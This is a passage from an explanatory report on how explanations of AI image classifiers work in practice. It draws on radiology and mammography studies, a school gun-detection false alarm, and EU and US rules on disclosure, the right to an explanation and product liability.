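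*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) uses the same interviews to examine trust. The researchers asked participants whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to know a sick bird's species before treating it, or rely on it in a game show with money at stake. Users generally trusted the app, but they checked its answers before accepting them and would not use it in some high-stakes situations. Birdwatchers can often check an answer against a reference photograph, unlike people who use an app to assess a mole.

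### Who sees explanations inside organisations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out how organisations use explanations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and around 30 described what their organisations had done with them. Explanations of individual predictions mostly went to the engineers who built the models, who used them for debugging before release. The explanations seldom reached the people affected by a decision.

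Bhatt and colleagues list eight example uses of explanations, five for engineers and three for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. The two that clearly involve images, a smile detector and an object detector for content moderation, are both among the five for engineers. None of the eight involves medical images. Most of the organisations interviewed belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network devoted to good practice in AI, and companies less interested in good practice may use explanations less.

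Interviewees gave several reasons why explanations stayed inside their organisations. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could leak information about the training data. Organisations also lacked a clear idea of what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that senior staff promoted the tools, but that explaining sometimes became "simply a checkbox". Explanations also often differed from the judgement of experts in the field. Many organisations treated that judgement as the right answer and tried to bring the two closer together.

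Such a disagreement is useful to an engineer because it may reveal a shortcut. But a company that shows users only the explanations its experts find sensible is selecting for plausibility. If the classifier relies on a hospital's marker in the image, the company withholds the maps that highlight the marker, and the doctor sees only maps that highlight lungs.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research with practitioners, reports that since 2023 organisations have been adopting responsible AI toolkits, including some for explanations, in their daily work and often using them to audit products. They also adapt the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME to show the features most relevant to a particular audience. This is a change from the situation that Bhatt and colleagues described. However, an explanation edited for an audience must be checked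 again for faithfulness. Technical knowledge does not guarantee careful use either. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, cites earlier work in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused explanation tools.

### Bleeding alerts in a teleradiology service

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed radiologists who had used a commercial product in their ordinary work. The radiologists read scans remotely for a national US service. The software, CINA, looks for bleeding on head CT scans and can display an overlay while the radiologist is reading. Sixty-five radiologists answered in the survey, which appeared in 2026:

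| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI reduces the risk that I overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I look less thoroughly if the AI reports no bleed | 6.2% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
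| I would recommend that we keep using the AI | 29.2% |

False alarms explain much of the dissatisfaction. In an evaluation the same group published in 2024, 2.7 per cent of the scans in the service showed a bleed. The software flagged about 76 per cent of those scans and about 8 per cent of the scans without a bleed. At those rates, 1,000 scans would produce about 20 correct alerts and 77 false ones. Although the software was right about more than nine scans in ten, nearly four out of five alerts were wrong. Most of the pictures shown to radiologists as bleeds would therefore have highlighted something else, such as a calcification or a streak left by the scanner.

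Doubting an alert makes sense under these conditions, but a radiologist who trusts the software only when it agrees with her cannot use it to correct her mistakes. The radiographers who trusted heat maps more when these matched their own reading had a similar problem. Some respondents asked for more precise localisation. Del Gaizo and colleagues suggest that clearer marks or confidence scores might help radiologists deal with conflicting alerts, but they did not test either.

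The answers about trust and vigilance also call for caution. Only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own impression, whereas radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment often gave up correct decisions to follow wrong advice. The products and tasks differ, but people may also misjudge how much advice influences them, or be reluctant to admit checking less carefully. Del Gaizo and colleagues decline to treat the 6.2 per cent as a measure of complacency.

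### Marks on mammograms

The longest record of software that marks suspicious areas in images comes from breast screening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching on the software's marks, which showed possible cancers. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for computer-aided detection, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

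*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared results from 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, or 30 more false alarms per 1,000 such women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

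Radiologists might have needed time to get used to the marks, and most of those facilities used film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) therefore examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, comparing 495,818 readings with the software and 129,807 without it. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it, and the false-alarm rates were almost the same.

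Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. With it, their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high (an odds ratio of 0.53). For a radiologist who detects 87 per cent of cancers unaided, that would mean detecting about 78 per cent. They suspected that some radiologists relied on the absence of marks from the software. The study did not randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without it, so differences between clinics or patients may also have contributed.

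These marks locate a suspected lesion but do not explain the result. The mammography record is therefore evidence about the localisation that many products now offer, and only indirect evidence about heat maps. It is still a useful warning, because the marks had seemed helpful in earlier, smaller studies, and US clinics had adopted them widely before researchers measured their effect in routine screening.

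### Newer AI in Swedish screening

Newer software has done much better. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious findings on higher-risk mammograms.

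Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44 per cent. False alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent of women. The extra detections could have been harmless tumours, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to establish that AI was better. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual procedure.

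These studies do not show whether the marks caused the different results in the United States and Sweden. The Swedish software was more accurate, and the trial changed the number of readers, the information they received about risk and the marks all at once. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is in the highest risk group may search it more carefully even without a mark. The American studies likewise compared the whole product with no product.

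Clinics could vary separately whether radiologists see an AI system's risk score and its marks. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) explain that software can show these to the radiologist, or hide them fully or partly so that her reading stays independent. Lång also led the MASAI trial. For their survey of Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, they contacted 105 and received responses from 47. Of those 47, 25 would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. The survey also found that more information would help radiologists judge whether to trust the assessments. Högberg and colleagues add that it remains unclear what kind of critical checking radiologists are expected to do.

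Some proposals would make the software's marks on mammograms irrelevant for most women. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which only those with a high AI score would go to a radiologist for a second read. This would have cut human reading by about 70 per cent and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. When the score decides who gets a second read, the patients most at risk from a mistake are those with low scores, and the software has marked nothing on their images for anyone to question.

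To measure what explanations do in practice, a hospital would have to give some radiologists the classifier's output with its overlay and others the output alone, then follow the patients. No such trial appears to have been published for an image classifier in routine use. Ud Din and colleagues' review involved real patients, but the emergency physicians received the predictions and heat maps together, so the study could not separate the effects of the two.

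### A snack packet mistaken for a gun

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that they largely left trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A case at an American school shows that responsibility can be unclear even when people review a system's output.

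On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, mistook the crumpled packet for one. Police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun. He later told reporters that officers had shown him the picture, and that he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out.

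The alert included camera images, so the people who received it could check whether the software was right. According to Omnilert, its own reviewers looked at the images and forwarded the alert to the school district's safety team. The district's team also looked, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not realise they had cancelled it and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

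The images were a good explanation by the standard of the maze experiments, since checking them took seconds and required no knowledge of the software. One group of reviewers had let the mistake through, but another used the images to catch it. The police came because of a failure in how people passed on the result of the review. The principal needed to know that somebody had already rejected the alert, and a heat map over the packet would not have shown her that.

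Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that the process had worked as intended, because the system had prompted people to check. The district's superintendent also defended the software, saying its job was to raise an alert for humans to review. Members of the county council called for an investigation into how the district used it. The saved picture showed what the software had reacted to, but not whether the company, the safety team, the principal or the police should be held responsible for what followed.

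### What makers of medical products disclose

An outsider assessing a medical product has to start with what its maker publishes. The FDA posts a summary for most devices it clears, stating what the device is for and how the maker tested it. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 devices, the makers reported only retrospective tests, in which the software analyses old cases. For 93, the summaries included no evaluation at more than one site, so an auditor could not use them to rule out that the device relied on the quirks of one hospital.

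European documents are no more informative. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products against a list of questions about transparency. The products scored between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent. The documentation often lacked information about the training data and the limits of safe use. An inspector would need this information to guess which shortcuts a classifier might have learned.

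The type of clearance also determines what a product may show. US regulations define triage software, which alerts staff to urgent scans, as software that does not mark a location in the original image. Another category covers software that highlights suspicious areas, and its makers must show that it improves readers' performance. That test evaluates the labels and marks together, and makers do not have to show that the marks reflect how the software reached its result. Clearance is therefore not evidence that an overlay is faithful.

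### What stays in the patient's record

An overlay can serve as evidence later only if somebody has kept it. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows software to save its findings as a structured report, an outline of a region, or a picture with the marks drawn on it. A technical profile from the organisation IHE describes how AI products should save measurements, locations and maps that give each pixel a value, so hospitals could store heat maps this way too. These standards do not require results to be stored, so whether an overlay is kept depends on the product and on how the hospital has set up its systems. There appears to be no published count of how many hospitals keep overlays.

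The choice of format matters to a patient who contests a diagnosis. A saved picture can show what the radiologist had in front of her if the record also states when the picture arrived. An auditor cannot repeat the analysis from the picture alone and would need the original scan, the exact software version and settings, and access to run the software. If the maker has since updated the classifier, the new version may give a different label and a different map for the same scan.

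Several radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues complained that the software's output sometimes arrived after they had finished with a scan, and one wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". If a stored overlay marks a bleed that the radiologist missed, but the record doesn't show when the mark appeared, she may seem to have ignored a warning she never saw. But if the hospital keeps only her report, the patient may never learn that the software had marked the bleed.

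## What the law requires and what an explanation can prove

A patient can contest a diagnosis only if she knows that software contributed to it and can get evidence of what the software did. Several European Union laws give people a right to such information, but each has its own conditions. Most patients whose X-rays a radiologist has read don't meet the conditions of the strongest laws. None of these laws specifically requires a heat map.

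### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result under Article 22. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation that decides how her data are used, such as an insurer or a hospital, must provide this information. The classifier's maker has to provide it only if it also makes that decision.

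Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as a credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The Austrian court in her case saw clear signs that this was untrue, because the information she received suggested very good credit, yet the assessment had led to the refusal.

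The Court ruled that the explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, not merely plausible. How the ruling applies to images is less certain. Suppose an insurer's classifier rejects a claim based on a photograph of a damaged car, and no employee looks at it. A faithful heat map would show the driver that the dent in the door mattered, but not why the software classified it as old damage, so the map alone would probably not meet the requirement. A counterfactual image is closer to the Court's suggestion about different data, but the driver would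 still need some assurance that the altered picture reflects how the classifier works and not changes that the image generator tends to make.

Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets as a reason not to disclose more. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation. The Court did not adopt these items as a minimum. An authority may therefore see material that the customer never sees, and the ruling does not establish that anyone may run the model on new cases.

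Most patients cannot use this right, because a doctor makes the diagnosis. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA may widen it slightly. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. By analogy, a hospital whose radiologists nearly always adopt the classifier's label might be making automated decisions, although no ruling discussed here goes that far. Evidence that radiologists rely too heavily on the classifier would then strengthen a patient's claim to an explanation. It might also show that the decision was unlawful, since Article 22 bars solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest.

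### What the AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the safety laws in Annex I. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes certain uses in policing, education and employment.

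Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, read the draft of this article as requiring interpretable output but not an explanation as computer scientists use the term, and the final wording is very similar. A maker could therefore comply without offering heat maps, by documenting what the label means and where the classifier fails. Fehr and colleagues found much of this information missing from the public documentation of radiology products. Article 13 obliges makers to give the information to the hospital, not to the patient.

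Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. It also requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

A maker that adds text explanations to help doctors interpret the output, which is one part of Article 14, may also increase the bias that the article warns about. In the experiments by Kayser and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong labels. Awareness is also a weak protection, since some of the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately and still followed many of its mistakes. An experiment that reported decisions on right and wrong labels separately would be better evidence of effective oversight,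 but Article 14 does not expressly require one.

### Whose images the right to an explanation covers

The AI Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an organisation that makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output must, on request, give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision.

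However, it covers only systems listed in Annex III, and of those it leaves out critical infrastructure. Medical devices that are high-risk only because of Annex I are therefore outside it. Applied to some typical image classifiers, the lists give the following results:

| Image classifier | Why it may be high-risk | Covered by Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray classifier in a hospital | Medical device (Annex I) | No |
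| Phone app that assesses moles | Medical device (Annex I) | No |
| Face recognition used by police on camera footage | Biometrics (Annex III) | Yes, subject to legal exceptions |
| Software that watches students for cheating during an exam | Education (Annex III) | Yes, if the university acts on it |
| Software that ranks emergency patients by their scans | Medical device, and possibly emergency patient triage (Annex III) | Unclear |
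| Software that looks for guns in school camera footage | Fits no entry in Annex III clearly | Probably not |

The triage case is unclear because Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems without specifying whether they include software that only moves a head scan up the radiologist's list.

Where Article 86 does apply, a heat map would be a small part of the explanation. A student accused of cheating needs to know what the software reported, who reviewed the footage and what other evidence the university relied on. A heat map highlighting her hands might also show her what the software reacted to, but the map alone wouldn't tell her how the university reached its decision.

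Organisations may also argue that their system is not high-risk. A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III can be exempt from that classification if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators could use such exceptions to avoid the safeguards, and the people affected would then lose their right under Article 86.

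### When the duties start

The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that amendments published that July kept this date but postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), these duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products under Annex I.

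Article 86 was not postponed, so the right has formally existed since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. It is unclear whether anyone can successfully invoke the right before December 2027.

The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the date the maker sold the first unit of that type and model. The new duties would therefore not apply to a classifier that a hospital buys in 2029 if the maker first sold it in early 2028 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86, so few people would be able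 to use that article at first.

The duties for medical devices may shrink further. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already offer equal protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14 for those products. In December 2025 it also proposed a broader reform of the medical device rules, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, AI devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could introduce specific rules for them later. So far, only machinery has moved to this lighter regime. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the device reform.

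### Evidence in a claim for compensation

A harmed patient may have more success under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product. It applies to products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

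If the maker doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

Under these rules, a heat map that highlights a hospital's marker could help make a claim plausible, even though it does not prove that the marker determined the label. The claimant could then ask for test results from different hospitals, records of known faults and details of the software version. The directive applies only to claims for compensation, so it does not help a patient who only wants to know how the software reached its result. It also concerns the maker's liability, while national law governs whether the radiologist was negligent.

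In the United States, the FDA directs its transparency expectations at device makers. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. An explanation of the logic is therefore desirable but not always expected. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. Neither document is binding or gives patients a right to an explanation.

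Adding an explanation does not exempt an image classifier from FDA review. US law exempts some software that advises doctors if those doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

### When the supplier has a stake in the explanation

Most of these rules leave the explanation to an organisation that may later have to defend the decision. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A developer looking for bugs is in a cooperative setting, while a bank explaining a refused loan to an applicant who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial one, because an explanation that reveals a fault would help the applicant's case.

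Their argument starts from the fact that a complicated model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. The supplier has to choose an explanation method, its settings and often a set of reference data for comparison. It has also chosen the model from many that would have been about equally accurate. Each of these choices may be defensible, and each can change the explanation. If nobody can show that one choice is more correct than another, the supplier can pick whichever explanation suits it, and the person affected has no good grounds for objecting.

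They showed this with tables of personal and medical data. When four methods explained the same prediction for the same person, two of them picked different features as the most important. On a standard collection of credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, so a bank could choose whether to tell an applicant about her savings or about the length of the loan. In another test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions for diabetes patients, but the explanations could be quite different even where the predictions matched.

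Da Silva found that heat map methods for images often disagree, so a company that had to justify a label could run several and submit the map that looked most medically sensible. Bordt and colleagues point out that suppliers can also falsify explanations outright.

They regard medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", since the maker of a skin cancer tool and the doctors who use it both want it to work. But a heat map made in a cooperative setting may later become evidence in an adversarial one. When a patient has a lung scan, the classifier's maker, the hospital and the patient all want the right diagnosis. If the patient sues two years later, the maker may want to show that the classifier based its result on her lungs, and the hospital may want to dispute that.

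Several measures would limit the maker's freedom to choose a favorable explanation. The maker could register its method, settings and reference data before anyone knows which cases will be disputed, and the software could save the explanation when it makes the decision. The maker might still choose a method that generally produces reassuring maps, but it could no longer choose one to suit a particular case. A court could also give an independent examiner access to the source code and training data, so that she could check that the maker had implemented the method properly. This would rule out falsification. Bordt and colleagues accept this but argue that she still couldn't prove that one defensible explanation was the correct one.

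Bordt and colleagues also argue that access to the classifier makes the supplier's explanation redundant, because an examiner who can submit her own inputs can test the classifier directly, for instance by comparing its error rates for different groups. The audits of image classifiers partly support this argument. Their most convincing results came from editing images or testing on outside data, but in several audits, heat maps or altered images first showed the auditors what to test. An examiner may therefore be right to set aside the supplier's heat map and still have good reason to make her own. This fits the recommendation of Bordt and colleagues, who object to the supplier controlling the test and acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods.

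Public bodies may get access more easily than patients. Article 77 of the amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain information and documentation through the regulator that supervises the market, but it does not expressly let them run the classifier.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

In a dispute about one image, an explanation competes with other evidence. The most useful kinds answer different questions:

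| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the label | What influenced the label, if an examiner has confirmed it by altering the image and running the same version again | Whether the label was right, and whether anybody relied on it |
| Test of error rates | How often the classifier is wrong for a given group of patients | Why it is wrong, and whether it was wrong about this patient |
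| Log | Which version ran, when it ran and what it reported | Whether anybody read the result |
| Record of human review | Who reviewed the image, when, and what they decided | How carefully they looked, and whether the software influenced them |

Suppose a patient claims she received unnecessary treatment because a classifier mistook a hospital marker for pneumonia. If an examiner removes the marker and the label changes to "healthy", the label depended on the marker. That does not prove the label caused the treatment, since the radiologist may have seen something suspicious herself. The best evidence would be a record of the radiologist's opinion from before she saw the label. In experiments, having doctors decide first did little to improve their judgement, but it does create this record.

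A log would show whether the software delivered its result before the radiologist finished with the scan. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and makers and hospitals to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months may be too short, because a missed cancer might not be found until the next screening. The Act also doesn't expressly require medical software to save its heat maps in the log.

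To decide who was responsible for the police search in Baltimore County, an investigator would need to know when the safety team cancelled the alert, whether the cancellation reached the principal, and when the principal called the police officer. The investigator could learn this only from a log of the messages and a record of the review.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Researchers have tested how some of this evidence affects people's judgement of a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. The detailed figures below come from a summary by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. The 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist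 had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable was:

| | AI found it | AI missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns, so the difference comes from what the AI reported. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had found fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent among those who also learned that half of the AI's alerts are false.

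That information is relevant because jurors know the alert was right, but the radiologist did not know this at the time. Overriding an alert is easier to defend if half of all alerts are false, and in the teleradiology service that Del Gaizo and colleagues studied, nearly four out of five were. A radiologist sued for overriding an alert would probably want the jury to hear that figure, which only a test of error rates could provide.

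The experiment did not vary whether the AI marked the bleed on the scan, so it cannot show how an overlay would affect a jury. A coloured patch over the bleed might make the mistake look more obvious than it was, because jurors would see the bleed already marked. Showing them the unmarked scan first might reduce this effect, but that would need to be tested separately.

A follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health* (2026) tested whether a record of human review affects how people assign fault. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged a head scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53 per cent did when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that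 such an experiment cannot predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Participants in both experiments judged short hypothetical cases, without the expert witnesses and cross-examination of a real trial.

If real juries react similarly, hospitals have a reason to record two readings whether or not the second one helps the patient. The second reading may not help much, since the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment rarely changed a finding they had already recorded.

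The results also suggest that the radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey who felt legally vulnerable when overriding the AI had reason to worry. A radiologist who overrides a correct alert risks more blame than one who misses a bleed that the software also missed. A radiologist who follows a false alert may cause an unnecessary scan or operation, but the experiments did not measure how jurors judge that mistake. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore make radiologists follow more alerts, both correct and false, however good the explanations are.
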